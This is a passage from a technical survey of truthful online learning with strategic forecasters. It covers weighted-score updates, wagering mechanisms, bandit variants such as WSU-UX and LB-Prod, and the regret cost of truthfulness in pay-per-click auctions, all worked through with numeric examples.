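Roughgarden and Schrijvers also simulated the worst-case constructions, and the deterministic algorithms reached factors of about 2.25 with the Brier rule and 2.21 with the spherical rule. They never saw a truthful algorithm do worse than the lower bound they had proved. This suggests the guarantee of 3.41 is too pessimistic, although a harder sequence of outcomes could exist.

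### How far the impossibility reaches

The paper's abstract rules out vanishing regret for any randomised algorithm when experts are selfish and the loss is absolute. The proofs cover only algorithms that multiply each expert's weight by a function of its own report and the outcome, and only experts who want a high raw weight. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, call the difference between caring about raw weight and caring about selection probability slight but important.

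The result also depends on using two different measures. The weights must follow a strictly proper score so that experts are honest, while the absolute loss measures the algorithm's performance. If the designer can judge the algorithm by the quadratic loss instead, the two measures are the same and the constructions no longer work. In the three-expert example, A's quadratic loss over the 900 rounds is 300 and B's is 400, so the algorithm was right to give A more weight. The impossibility result therefore does not contradict MWU's guarantee under proper losses. However, if experts care about their selection probability, the algorithm needs a different update even when the loss is proper.

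## Can an algorithm be truthful and still learn as fast?

For proper losses, an algorithm can be truthful and still learn as fast as Hedge, up to a constant factor. Freeman and colleagues found an update that is truthful for myopic experts who care about their selection probability and has regret of order √(T ln K). They built it from wagering mechanisms, in which forecasters stake money on their forecasts and divide the pot according to accuracy.

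### Bets that reward honesty

In parimutuel betting, the usual system at racetracks, everyone who backs the winner shares the pot in proportion to their stakes. The best bet therefore depends on how others have bet. Suppose others have staked $90 on one horse and $10 on its only rival, and a bettor gives the favourite a 60% chance. A $1 bet on the favourite returns $0.67 on average and a $1 bet on the rival returns $3.67, so she should back the horse she expects to lose.

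*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) traces this problem to the denominator of the payout, the total stake of the winners. MWU has the same problem because it divides by the total weight. An earlier paper by the same group, *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (2008), considers a rule that shares the pot in proportion to stake × score. This rule is MWU with η = 1 if the stakes are the weights and the score is 1 minus the loss. The paper shows that the rule is not truthful, but suggests that it is approximately truthful in many practical situations, because a player in a large group has little influence on the denominator.

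That is too optimistic, because the denominator may differ between the two outcomes even if no single player can move it. In the three-expert example, where the rivals report 0 and expert 1 believes 0.5, expert 1's best report under MWU was about 0.533. With 999 rivals reporting 0, it is about 0.667, and the lie raises expert 1's expected selection probability by about 1.6% in relative terms, compared with 0.05% with two rivals.

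The 2008 paper's solution is the weighted-score mechanism. Each player stakes some money and reports a probability. Once the outcome is known, each player receives

payout = stake × (1 − own loss + average loss).

The loss can be any proper loss between 0 and 1, and the average loss weights each player's loss by their stake. Suppose one player stakes $10 and reports 0.8, another stakes $30 and reports 0.4, and the event happens. Their quadratic losses are 0.04 and 0.36, and the average loss is 0.28. The first player receives $12.40 and the second $27.60, which adds up to the $40 in the pot.

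Freeman and colleagues omit the division by the total staked from their formula, which is correct only if the stakes sum to 1, as selection probabilities do. Without the division, the two players above would together receive $476.80 from a pot of $40.

The first player's loss affects her payout twice, once directly and once through the average, and combining the two gives a payout of $12.70 − 7.5 × her loss. The 7.5 is her stake times the other player's share of the pot, so it does not depend on the outcome or on anyone's report. The $12.70 depends on the outcome and on the other player's report, but not on hers. She therefore maximises her expected payout by minimising her expected loss, and with a proper loss she does that by reporting honestly.

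Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that when other players in the weighted-score mechanism disagree, anyone can make a guaranteed profit by reporting something in between. If two rivals with equal stakes report 0.2 and 0.8, their average quadratic loss is 0.34 whatever happens, while a report of 0.5 loses only 0.25. A player who has a belief still does best by reporting it, so the mechanism remains truthful, but a player who knows nothing can also profit. This is reasonable in a learning algorithm, since 0.5 was a better forecast than the rivals' on average. However, it means that a growing weight does not prove private knowledge.

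### From stakes to weights

Freeman and colleagues treat each expert's selection probability as its money. Each round, the experts bet this money in a weighted-score mechanism, and the payouts become their selection probabilities for the next round. The mechanism pays out exactly what it takes in, so the probabilities always sum to 1 and the algorithm never has to rescale them.

Staking everything makes the weights move too fast. Suppose two experts start at 0.5, one always reports 0, the other always reports 1, and the event happens four times in a row. The losing expert's weight is squared each round, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.0625, 0.004 and then 0.000015. A weight can at most double in one round, so this expert would need 16 correct rounds to get back above 0.5. Freeman and colleagues therefore let each expert stake only a fraction η of its weight and keep the rest:

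new weight = (1 − η) × old weight + η × old weight × (1 − own loss + average loss).

This simplifies to

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × relative loss),

where relative loss is the expert's own loss minus the average loss, weighted by selection probability. This is the Weighted-Score Update (WSU). With η = 0.05, the losing expert would still have a weight of 0.45 after four bad rounds.

The 2014 paper arrives at the same formula from the opposite direction. It proves that, for bets on a yes/no event, five properties determine the payout rule almost completely:

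- The rule treats all players alike.
- A player's expected payout rises as her own report gets closer to the true probability.
- Her expected payout falls as another player's report gets closer.
- Splitting a stake among several accounts changes nothing.
- Multiplying every stake by the same factor leaves everyone's share unchanged.

The only smooth rules with these properties are weighted-score mechanisms that use the quadratic loss and scale all transfers by a constant between 0 and 1. When the stakes are the experts' weights, this constant is WSU's η. Lambert and colleagues recommend setting it to 1, so that players can lose nearly everything they stake, but a learning algorithm needs a small value.

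The protection against false identities does not carry over to WSU. A bettor gains nothing by splitting her money between two accounts, but WSU gives every expert a starting weight without requiring any money. If ten experts start with 10% each and one of them registers again under another name, its two identities together start with 2/11 of the weight, or about 18%. Although WSU protects against false reports, an operator would need some other way to stop false identities.

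### The three-expert example again

Take the example in which MWU rewarded a lie, with three experts, η = 0.5, and two rivals who report 0. Under WSU, if expert 1 believes 0.5 and reports p, its expected selection probability in the next round is

1/3 + (p − p²)/9.

This is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 36.11%. Reporting 0.533, the best lie under MWU, lowers it by about 0.0001. The formula is the same if the rivals report 1 instead of 0, so expert 1 does not need to guess their reports.

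MWU can be rewritten as WSU with a learning rate of η / (1 − η × average loss), which is higher in rounds where the experts do badly on average. In the example, an honest report gives a rate of 0.8 if the event happens, because both rivals are then completely wrong, and 0.52 if it does not. Reducing its loss therefore increases expert 1's weight more if the event happens, so it reports a higher probability than it believes. WSU keeps the rate at 0.5 in both cases. When η is small, the two rates are almost equal, so the algorithms behave almost identically.

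*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) states that an update is truthful under a proper loss if it is linear in the loss, with the same slope for both outcomes. Hedge fails because it is exponential in the loss. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) explains that MWU's factor, 1 − η × loss, is a linear approximation of Hedge's, but that dividing by the total weight still distorts the incentive to report truthfully.

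Linearity is sufficient for truthfulness but not necessary. Truthfulness requires that an expert's next selection probability, with the other reports held fixed, be a proper scoring rule. For example, the spherical rule is a nonlinear function of the quadratic loss but still proper. Linearity does, however, rule out most of the standard ways to speed up learning, such as making the penalty grow faster than the loss.

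### How fast WSU learns

The regret proof is shorter than Hedge's, because WSU's weights are already probabilities. The best expert starts with a weight of 1/K, and each round multiplies it by 1 − η × relative loss. The result is a probability, so it can never exceed 1:

The algorithm gives each of the K experts a starting weight of 1/K. In each round, it multiplies an expert's weight by 1 − η × relative loss, where relative loss is the expert's loss minus the weighted average loss of all the experts. This update keeps the weights summing to 1, and they stay nonnegative when η is small enough, so an expert's weight after T rounds is at most 1:

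(1/K) × (1 − η × relative loss in round 1) × … × (1 − η × relative loss in round T) ≤ 1.

Take logarithms, and use the fact that ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x² when x is at most 1/2. Relative losses lie between −1 and 1, so their squares add up to at most T, and

−(sum of the best expert's relative losses) ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT.

The sum of the best expert's relative losses is its total loss minus the algorithm's, so the left side is the regret. Setting η = √(ln K / T) gives a regret of at most 2√(T ln K).

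For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 96. A similar proof for Hedge gives about 68, and a sharper one gives about 34. Because WSU is truthful, its bound also holds for belief regret, unlike Hedge's.

If T is unknown, Freeman and colleagues use a doubling trick. The algorithm starts by assuming a short run. Whenever the run outlasts the assumed length, the algorithm doubles that length and resets every weight to 1/K. This raises the bound to about 6.8√(T ln K), or 328 in the example, which is more than the 250 that a forecaster would lose by always reporting 0.5. The bound still grows at the right rate, but it is of little use until the run is much longer. The resets also weaken the incentives slightly, because a report in the last round before a reset has no effect on the expert's next weight.

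WSU's regret bound is smaller when forecasting is easy. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) proves a bound of order √(Λ ln K) + ln K, where Λ is the algorithm's own total loss. If WSU has a total loss of 50 over 1,000 rounds with 10 experts, this is about 13, compared with 48 for √(T ln K), ignoring constants.

Freeman and colleagues also note that WSU is a coin-betting algorithm, a type that Orabona and Pál introduced in 2016 without considering incentives. Each expert starts with wealth 1/K and bets a fraction η of it every round on a "coin" whose outcome is the average loss minus the expert's own loss. An expert who keeps beating the average gains wealth. The regret proof uses the fact that no expert's wealth can exceed 1, so no expert can beat the average by much in total.

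WSU-Aggr is a variant that predicts the weighted average of the reports instead of following one expert at random. It updates the weights in the same way, so it is also truthful, and the same regret bound holds when the loss is convex.

### The gap for quadratic loss

Under the quadratic loss, truthfulness may still increase regret. Hedge with averaged reports has regret of order ln K, which does not grow with T, but the best proven regret bound for WSU-Aggr grows with T when the algorithm's loss does.

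Hedge's advantage comes from the curvature of the quadratic loss. When experts disagree, the loss of the averaged forecast is lower than the experts' average loss by the variance of their reports. This gap lets Hedge use a constant learning rate however long the run is. WSU's proof does not use the gap.

A small change to WSU would use it, but at the expense of truthfulness. Replace each expert's loss in the update with

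2 × (averaged forecast − outcome) × report.

This is the expert's contribution to the slope of the algorithm's own loss. The weights still sum to 1, and with η = 1/4 a similar proof gives a regret of at most 4 ln K, or about 9 for ten experts over any number of rounds. But the new loss is linear in the report, so experts do best by making extreme reports, as they do under the absolute loss. For example, if the averaged forecast is 0.5, an expert with little weight who believes 0.6 does best by reporting 1. The failure of this loss does not prove that a truthful algorithm with regret of order ln K is impossible.

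Freeman and colleagues left the question open in 2020, Sadeghi and Fazel still listed it as unsolved in 2023, and it appears to remain open. Komiyama and colleagues have since designed a truthful algorithm for experts who plan further ahead, but its regret also grows with the square root of T.

### Tests on football forecasts

Freeman and colleagues tested WSU on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest in which members of the public gave probabilities for National Football League games. In the 2018–19 season, 302 of the 15,702 participants forecast all 267 games. In 2019–20, which also had 267 games, 375 of 15,140 did. For each panel size, the researchers drew ten random groups from the people with complete records and ran each algorithm 50 times on each group, using the quadratic loss.

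WSU had almost the same regret as MWU, and WSU-Aggr had almost the same regret as MWU with averaged reports. Hedge did better than both, as the theory predicts for quadratic loss. These results are more informative than the regret bound, because the bound is about 50 for ten experts and 267 games, and someone who reported 0.5 for every game would lose only 67 in total.

The experiment gave every algorithm the same fixed set of forecasts, made by people who had never dealt with any of the algorithms. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours MWU, since real experts might have misreported to it. The forecasts may also have already been distorted, because FiveThirtyEight ranked its most accurate forecasters on a public leaderboard. So the tests show that WSU learns about as fast as MWU from the same reports. Whether people would report more honestly to WSU, and whether the forecasts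 would improve as a result, remains untested.

Freeman and colleagues also ran a simulation with 50 experts and 2,500 rounds, in which the event's probability rose from 0.4 to 0.6 halfway through. WSU again matched MWU, but this time Hedge did worse than the others. Every algorithm that averaged reports had negative regret, meaning it beat the best expert. This happened because the experts' reports were random and centred on 0.5 as a group. A forecast of 0.5 loses 0.25 per round, while the typical expert in even the best groups loses about 0.31. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of averaging noisy reports more than it shows which algorithm learns best.

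### Choosing several experts at once

Many contests reward several top forecasters, as Kaggle's basketball contest did in 2023 when it paid the top eight. Sadeghi and Fazel study algorithms that choose m experts each round, and they measure the value of the chosen set by either its average utility or its product utility. The average utility is 1 minus the experts' average loss. The product utility is 1 minus the product of their losses, so it is high if at least one of them forecasts well. It suits problems such as filling a computer's cache, where only one chosen expert needs to predict which file a user will request.

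The simplest method runs WSU with a separate weight for every possible set of m experts. Its regret is of order √(mT ln(K/m)), but choosing 5 experts from 100 would require more than 75 million weights.

Sadeghi and Fazel therefore propose running m copies of WSU, each of which chooses one expert. Each copy rewards experts for what they would add to the choices of earlier copies. The regret is of order √(mT ln K) + m ln K. For the average utility, this regret is measured against the best set of m experts. For the product utility, it is measured against only a fraction of the best set's value, which can be as low as 63%, because finding the best set is computationally hard.

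They state that this algorithm is truthful for both utilities. For the average utility, an expert's reward in each copy is linear in its own loss with a fixed slope, so reporting honestly maximises its expected weight there. The claim is doubtful for the product utility, because the slope depends on the losses of the experts already chosen, and therefore on the outcome. Suppose m = 2 and the first copy has chosen an expert who reported 0.9. In the second copy, an expert's reward is 1 minus its loss, multiplied by 0.01 if the event happens and by 0.81 if it does not. An expert who believes the probability is 0.5 maximises its expected weight in that copy by reporting about 0.01. The same problem affects the method with one weight per set.

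For the average utility, another algorithm adds random noise to each expert's total loss and chooses the m experts with the lowest results. Its regret is of order √(T ln(K/m)), without the extra factor of √m, but it is only approximately truthful, which means an expert's best report is guaranteed to be close to its belief. How close depends on the length of the run. For 284 games and 5 experts chosen from 20, the guarantee allows a report up to 0.16 away from the belief. If the 5 are chosen from 100, it allows 0.26.

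Sadeghi and Fazel compared the two algorithms on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for the 284 games of the 2022–23 season, choosing 5 experts from groups of 20 and 100. They found similar regret for both algorithms. To represent misreporting under the noisy algorithm, they shifted each forecast by a random amount within the guarantee. Random errors partly cancel out across experts, but strategic experts might all shade their reports in the same direction, so this test is also weak evidence of how either algorithm would perform with experts who were trying to be chosen.

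## What does truthfulness cost when only one expert is heard?

WSU needs every expert's report in every round, which an operator cannot always get. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* gives the example of an agency that pays one forecaster a fixed fee, say $1,000, to research the next event, while the others earn and report nothing. A forecaster who wants another fee cares about being selected again, so the agency needs a selection rule that rewards honest reports.

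EXP3, the standard algorithm for this kind of bandit feedback, has regret of order √(KT ln K) but is not truthful. Rivals' reports no longer distort the chosen expert's incentive, since the algorithm never receives them, but its exponential weight cuts still give that expert a reason to misreport. With two equally weighted experts and η = 0.5, a chosen expert whose belief is 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.71.

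Freeman and colleagues found a truthful alternative in 2020, but its regret was of order T^(2/3), which grows faster than √T. For the next four years it was unclear whether truthfulness required this higher regret.

### Why WSU breaks down

If WSU uses EXP3's loss estimates, which divide the chosen expert's loss by its selection probability, the chosen expert's update becomes

new weight = old weight − η × loss × (1 − old weight).

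The update subtracts nearly the same amount from a small weight as from a moderate one. With η = 0.05, an expert with a weight of 0.01 and a loss of 1 gets a new weight of 0.01 − 0.0495 = −0.0395, which cannot be a probability. EXP3 avoids this by multiplying the weight by exp(−5), which is small but positive.

Resetting negative weights to zero would make them valid again, but the algorithm would no longer be truthful. The expert in the example reaches zero at a loss of about 0.2, and a larger loss doesn't reduce its weight any further. If it believes the probability is 0.5, an honest report has a quadratic loss of 0.25 whatever happens, so the expert is certain to lose all its weight. If it reports 1 instead, it has a 50% chance of zero loss and of keeping its weight of 0.01.

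### WSU-UX

Freeman and colleagues solve the problem by making the algorithm explore. In Weighted-Score Update with Uniform Exploration (WSU-UX), the algorithm picks an expert completely at random in a fraction γ of rounds, and follows the weights in the rest:

selection probability = (1 − γ) × weight + γ/K.

The algorithm selects each expert with probability at least γ/K, so no recorded loss can exceed K/γ. If γ is at least 2ηK, an expert can lose at most half its weight in a single round. The algorithm remains truthful because reports cannot affect the random exploration, and the chosen expert's weight falls linearly with its loss at a rate the algorithm fixes before the expert reports.

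The regret is at most

γT + ηKT/γ + (ln K)/η + 2ηKT.

The first term is the regret from picking experts at random, and (ln K)/η is the regret from learning slowly. The term 2ηKT comes from noise in the estimated losses, and EXP3's bound has a similar term. WSU-UX has higher regret than EXP3 because of the term ηKT/γ, which does not appear in EXP3's bound.

That term exists because the algorithm updates weights linearly, so noise lowers them. For example, a weight that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of where it started. Under Hedge, equal and opposite losses cancel exactly, because exp(−x) × exp(x) = 1. The noise is greatest for experts that the algorithm rarely picks. If one of them is the best expert, its weight falls further than its losses justify, and the algorithm takes longer to return to it. Freeman and colleagues note that if the best expert never lost anything, WSU-UX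 would have the same guarantee as EXP3.

With the best η and γ found in the paper, the regret is at most 2(4T)^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3), or about 143,000 for ten experts and 1,000,000 rounds. With ten experts, this bound improves on always reporting 0.5 only in runs longer than about 190,000 rounds.

In experiments, WSU-UX did much better than its regret bound. Freeman and colleagues compared it with EXP3 on the same FiveThirtyEight football forecasts they had used to test WSU, and its regret was only slightly higher than EXP3's. In their simulation with 50 experts and 2,500 rounds, the two algorithms performed almost identically. These results suggested that the bound might be too pessimistic, but 267 football games could not settle the question, because for ten experts and 267 rounds the bound is about 595, more than any forecaster could lose. As in the tests of WSU, the reports were fixed in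 advance.

### A sequence that defeats every tuning

*On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* proves that WSU-UX cannot guarantee regret of a lower order than T^(2/3). For any permitted η and γ, and any long enough run, some sequence of losses causes regret of that order.

Tuning fails if η is below T^(−2/3) (0.0001 for a million rounds), because the algorithm learns too slowly. It also fails if γ is above T^(−1/3) (0.01 for a million rounds), because the algorithm explores too much. With two experts whose losses differ by 1 in every round, half of the random picks go to the worse expert, which adds at least 5,000 to the regret over a million rounds.

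For all other tunings, the proof uses a single sequence with two experts. In each of the first 1% of rounds, expert 1 loses 1 and expert 2 loses 0. In each of the remaining 99%, expert 1 loses 0 and expert 2 loses 1. Expert 1 is much better overall but does worse at first.

Suppose there are a million rounds, with η = 0.001 and γ = 0.01. Expert 1's weight falls during the first 10,000 rounds until the algorithm picks it almost only when exploring, about once in 200 rounds. Each time, the algorithm records a loss of 200 and cuts the weight by 20%. This estimate is right on average, since expert 1 lost 200 over those 200 rounds. But once expert 2 starts to lose, expert 1's weight grows by only about 0.1% per round, so making up for a 20% cut takes 223 rounds. For every 200 rounds in which expert 1 did badly, the algorithm therefore needs about 23 extra rounds to restore the weight, and it loses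 1 in nearly all of them.

Reducing η makes the cuts smaller, but the algorithm learns more slowly. Raising γ also makes them smaller, because the algorithm picks expert 1 more often and records a smaller loss each time, but it then spends more rounds exploring. The paper proves that the regret on this sequence is at least a constant times each of these three terms, added together:

1/η + ηKT/γ + γT.

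The three terms multiply to KT² for any η and γ, so at least one of them is at least K^(1/3)T^(2/3), the cube root of KT².

Most of the proof is about expert 1's recovery. Its weight must fall low enough in the first stage to make the algorithm's estimates of its loss very noisy, then recover in the second stage so that the algorithm is mostly following expert 1 by the end. Recovery needs proof because picking expert 1 in the second stage doesn't raise its weight, since the algorithm records a loss of zero. Its weight rises only when the algorithm picks expert 2. The paper shows that expert 1 very probably has at least a quarter of the weight again after another 20% of the rounds.

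The result describes how regret grows in very long runs, and the minimum regret it guarantees can be small. When η is too low, for example, the proof guarantees a regret of at least T^(2/3)/200, which is only 50 for a million rounds. The result also applies only to WSU-UX. The paper leaves open whether another truthful algorithm could reach √T, although it argues that WSU-UX was a natural choice because truthfulness leaves few design options.

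### Discounting the recorded loss

In 2024, Zimmert and Marinov, in *PRODuctive bandits*, showed that a small change to WSU-UX is enough to reach almost the same rate as EXP3. They multiply the recorded loss by a discount:

recorded loss = (loss / selection probability) × (1 − η / selection probability).

The discount is negligible for experts that the algorithm often picks and large for those it rarely picks. In the example above, the algorithm picks expert 1 with probability 0.005, so the discount is 20%. The algorithm records a loss of 160 instead of 200 and cuts expert 1's weight by 16%, which takes about 174 rounds to undo. The weight now recovers slightly too quickly instead of too slowly.

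The discount does not affect truthfulness, because it depends only on η and the selection probability. The expert's report cannot change either of them, so the expert's new weight is still a linear function of its loss.

Zimmert and Marinov explain the change by comparing WSU with Hedge. Hedge multiplies a weight by exp(−x), where x is η times the recorded loss minus an adjustment that keeps the weights summing to 1. For small x,

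exp(−x) ≈ 1 − x + x²/2,

and WSU uses only 1 − x. Under full information this hardly matters, because x is never larger than η. With η = 0.05, the error is at most about 0.001. Under bandit feedback, x can be as large as 0.5, where Hedge would multiply the weight by 0.61 and WSU-UX multiplies it by 0.50.

Adding the missing x²/2 would correct most of the error, but x² contains the square of the loss, so the update would no longer be linear and experts could gain by lying. Zimmert and Marinov's discount approximates this correction while keeping the update linear. An exact second-order correction would reduce the recorded loss by a fraction η × loss / (2 × selection probability). Their discount leaves out the loss and the 2, which makes it at least twice as large. In the example, Hedge would cut expert 1's weight by 18%, compared with 20% under WSU-UX and 16% with the discount.

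The discount adds little regret. It makes the algorithm underestimate each expert's loss by η × loss / selection probability on average. The algorithm's own expected loss weights each expert's loss by its selection probability, so the probabilities cancel and the algorithm underestimates its own loss by at most ηK per round, or ηKT in total. This is the same order as the noise term already in EXP3's regret bound. The discount on the best expert's loss also cancels the term that gave WSU-UX a worse regret rate.

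The algorithm therefore no longer needs much exploration. With γ = 2ηK, Zimmert and Marinov's proof bounds the regret by (ln K)/η + 6ηKT. (Their theorem sets γ to ηK/2, which appears to be a slip, since the lemma behind it requires at least 2ηK. The difference affects only the constant.) With the best η, the bound is about 4.9√(KT ln K). For ten experts and a million rounds, the bound is about 23,500, compared with 143,000 for the original WSU-UX.

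### An update that needs no division

Zimmert and Marinov's second algorithm, LB-Prod, does not estimate missing losses. "Prod" refers to an older family of algorithms, including WSU, that multiply weights by a linear function of the loss. "LB" stands for log-barrier, a measure of how far the new weights have moved from the old ones. It penalises changes to small weights more heavily than Hedge's measure does. An algorithm that uses the log-barrier multiplies each estimated loss by the expert's selection probability, which cancels the division by that probability in the estimate.

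The resulting update has two steps:

1. Take η × weight × loss away from the chosen expert's weight.
2. Share that amount among all the experts, including the chosen one, in proportion to the squares of their weights.

Suppose three experts have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and η = 0.1. The algorithm picks the second expert, who has a loss of 0.5. It takes 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015 from that expert's weight and shares it among all three in the proportions 0.36 to 0.09 to 0.01. The new weights are about 0.612, 0.288 and 0.100.

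The algorithm uses squared weights to treat rarely chosen experts fairly. It deducts η × w × loss from an expert with weight w only when it picks that expert, which happens with probability w, so the average deduction is η × w² × loss. The expert also receives a share proportional to w², so its weight rises on average if its loss is below a threshold that is the same for every expert. If the shares were proportional to w instead, experts with small weights would gain weight even when they were no better than the others.

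An expert can lose at most a fraction η of its weight in one round, so the weights stay positive without forced exploration. The chosen expert gets back a fixed share of the weight it gives up, so it still does best by minimizing its expected loss, which under a proper loss means reporting its belief. The regret is of order √(KT ln T).

### Easier environments

The bounds so far cover the worst case. Often each expert's loss is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and an algorithm can then identify the best expert and mostly stop exploring.

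TS-Prod, Zimmert and Marinov's third algorithm, does well in both cases without advance knowledge of which one applies. It is a linear approximation of an earlier algorithm, Tsallis-INF. It divides the chosen expert's payment in proportion to each weight raised to the power 1.5, which places it between WSU-UX, which uses the weights themselves, and LB-Prod, which uses their squares. It also discounts losses, and its learning rate shrinks over time, so T need not be known in advance.

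Against any sequence, its regret is of order √(KT), plus a smaller term of K ln T. If the losses are random and one expert is better than all the others, its regret is of order

the sum of (ln T) / gap over all the other experts,

where an expert's gap is its average loss minus the best expert's. With ten experts, a million rounds and nine gaps of 0.1, this is about 1,200, ignoring constants. Ten times as many rounds would add only about 200, while √(KT) would more than triple. The advantage shrinks if the experts are hard to tell apart. With gaps of 0.01, the formula gives about 12,000, and √(KT) is the better guarantee.

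### What the comparison means

| Algorithm | Truthful for myopic experts? | Order of worst-case regret | 1,000,000 rounds, 10 experts, constants ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3 | no | √(KT ln K) | 4,800 |
| WSU-UX | yes | T^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3) | 28,000 |
| WSU-UX with discounted losses | yes | √(KT ln K) | 4,800 |
| LB-Prod | yes | √(KT ln T) | 11,800 |
| TS-Prod | yes | √(KT) | 3,200 |

TS-Prod matches the √(KT) lower bound for bandit feedback, which applies even when every expert is honest. The gap between 28,000 and 3,200 was therefore due to WSU-UX. For myopic experts and a proper loss, requiring truthfulness raises regret by at most a constant factor. Hearing only one expert still increases regret, since the corresponding figure for WSU under full information is about 1,500, but this increase would also occur with honest experts.

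Zimmert and Marinov ran no experiments, and it is unclear how strongly their algorithms would motivate real forecasters. With a million rounds and ten experts, the best η for the discounted version of WSU-UX is about 0.0002. At that η, a chosen expert with a weight of 0.1 lowers its expected weight by only about 0.00002 if it reports 1 when it believes the probability is 0.7. Almost any other motive, such as wanting to please an audience, could outweigh that loss.

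Truthfulness matters most for experts with small weights, because EXP3 gives them the strongest incentive to exaggerate. With the usual learning rate for the same run, an expert with a weight of 0.1 whose belief is 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.701, but if its weight has fallen to 0.001, its best report is about 0.77. If one of these low-weight experts is the best, its exaggeration makes that harder to discover.

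The conclusion that truthfulness adds little regret depends on experts looking only one round ahead. *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, the earlier version of Zimmert and Marinov's paper, leaves open what happens when experts care about later rounds. Komiyama and colleagues have since found a truthful bandit algorithm for such experts, but its regret is again of order T^(2/3), and they suspect but have not proved that no truthful algorithm can do better. In some auctions, where participants also make payments, it has been proved that truthful algorithms must have regret of at least order T^(2/3).

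## Why does truthfulness cost regret in auctions run by bandit algorithms?

Search engines face a bandit problem when they sell advertising. In a pay-per-click auction, an advertiser pays only if a user clicks on her ad, so the auctioneer needs to know how often users click on each ad, and can find out only by showing it. The k advertisers correspond to the experts. Each has a private value for a click and submits a bid, which may differ from that value. In each of T rounds, the auctioneer fills one ad space and sees whether the user clicks, but learns nothing about the ads not shown. In the simplest model, advertisers bid once, before the first round, and pay after the last.

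An auction's allocation rule determines whose ad to show, and its payment rule determines what each advertiser owes. An advertiser's profit is the value of her clicks minus her payment, so the payment rule can keep her honest. Unpaid experts can't be kept honest this way.

Two papers independently showed that truthfulness raises regret in these auctions from order √T to order T^(2/3). *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) measures regret in social welfare, the total value of the clicks to the advertisers who get them. Payments don't change welfare, because they only move money from advertisers to the auctioneer. Regret is the welfare lost compared with always showing the ad with the highest value per click × click rate. Suppose one ad has a click rate of 10% and a value of $1 per click, and a second has a click rate of 4% and a value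 of $2. The first is worth 10 cents per round on average and the second 8 cents, so each round given to the second adds 2 cents of regret.

*The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (Devanur and Kakade, 2009) measures revenue instead. Its benchmark is what a second-price auction would earn with known click rates, which is 8 cents per round in this example.

### What an honest bidder has to pay

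Both papers require truthfulness for every click sequence. A click sequence is a table that records, for each ad and each round, whether the user would click if the auction showed that ad. An advertiser must earn at least as much by bidding her true value as by making any other bid, whatever the table contains and whatever the others bid. She therefore doesn't need any beliefs about the click rates to know that bidding honestly is best.

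A theorem that Myerson proved in 1981, and that Archer and Tardos later generalised, shows what such an auction must look like if the payment rule can see the whole table. The allocation must be monotone, meaning that a higher bid never gets an advertiser fewer clicks. If an advertiser with a value of zero pays nothing, the payment must be

payment = bid × clicks − (area under the curve of clicks at lower bids).

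Suppose an advertiser bids $5 and gets 100 clicks. She would have got 40 clicks with a bid between $2 and $3, and none with a bid below $2. The area under her click curve up to $5 is 40 × $1 + 100 × $2 = $240, so she pays $500 − $240 = $260. This equals the lowest bid that would have won each click, added up over all 100 clicks, which is $2 for each of the first 40 and $3 for each of the other 60. An advertiser who values a click at $2.50 wants only the first 40 clicks, and she gets exactly those by bidding $2.50.

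### Why the auction cannot learn from every round

Calculating this payment requires knowing how many clicks the advertiser would have received if she had bid less. But a lower bid would have changed which ads the auction showed, and therefore what the algorithm learned and which ads it showed later.

For example, suppose two advertisers compete over two rounds, and users would click on advertiser 1's ad both times. The allocation rule works as follows:

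- If she bids $1.50 or more, she gets both rounds.
- If she bids between $0.50 and $1.50, her rival gets the first round. The rival also gets the second round if the user clicks, and advertiser 1 gets it if the user does not.
- If she bids less than $0.50, she gets neither round.

This is a sensible way to learn, because the auction gives the second round to the rival only if the rival's ad has done well. But suppose advertiser 1 bids $2 and wins both rounds. The lowest bid that would have won her the second click is $0.50 if the user would have ignored the rival's ad in the first round, and $1.50 if the user would have clicked on it. The auction never showed the rival's ad, so it cannot determine which price to charge.

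The auction cannot solve the problem by always charging the same price for the second click. If it always charges $1.50, an advertiser who values a click at $1.60 makes $0.20 from an honest bid. But if the user would have ignored the rival's ad, the advertiser could make $1.10 by bidding $1, because she would win only the second round and pay $0.50. If the auction always charges $0.50 for the second click, an advertiser who values a click at $1.20 gains $0.40 by bidding $1.50 when the user would have clicked on the rival's ad.

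The problem arises because the first round depends on the bids and also affects a later round. Babaioff and colleagues prove that in a truthful auction with two advertisers, any round whose result can affect later rounds must show the same ad whatever the bids are. They call an allocation rule with this property exploration-separated. The auction therefore cannot learn from clicks in rounds where the bids affect which ad is shown.

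They also prove that the allocation must be monotone in each round, not only in total. If an advertiser could lose a particular round by raising her bid, the charge for her higher bid would depend on whether users would have clicked on her ad in that round, which is unknown because the auction showed another ad.

Exploration rounds must also be free, because an advertiser gets them however little she bids, so the lowest bid that would have won those clicks is zero. Devanur and Kakade note that if the auction accepts a new bid each round, advertisers might try to bid only in the free rounds. They suggest choosing those rounds at random.

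Devanur and Kakade point out that a 2007 bandit auction by Gonen and Pavlov is not truthful, though Gonen and Pavlov described it that way. The only prices that would make it truthful depend on clicks the auction does not observe.

### Where T^(2/3) comes from

The simplest exploration-separated auction first shows every ad equally often for a total of n rounds, for free. It then multiplies each advertiser's clicks by her bid and gives all the remaining rounds to the advertiser with the highest product. If advertiser A gets 120 clicks and bids $1, and B gets 50 clicks and bids $2, A wins by 120 to 100. She pays 100/120, or about $0.83, for each later click, which is the lowest bid that would have won. Her bid affects whether she wins but not the price or the click counts, so she has no reason to misreport her value.

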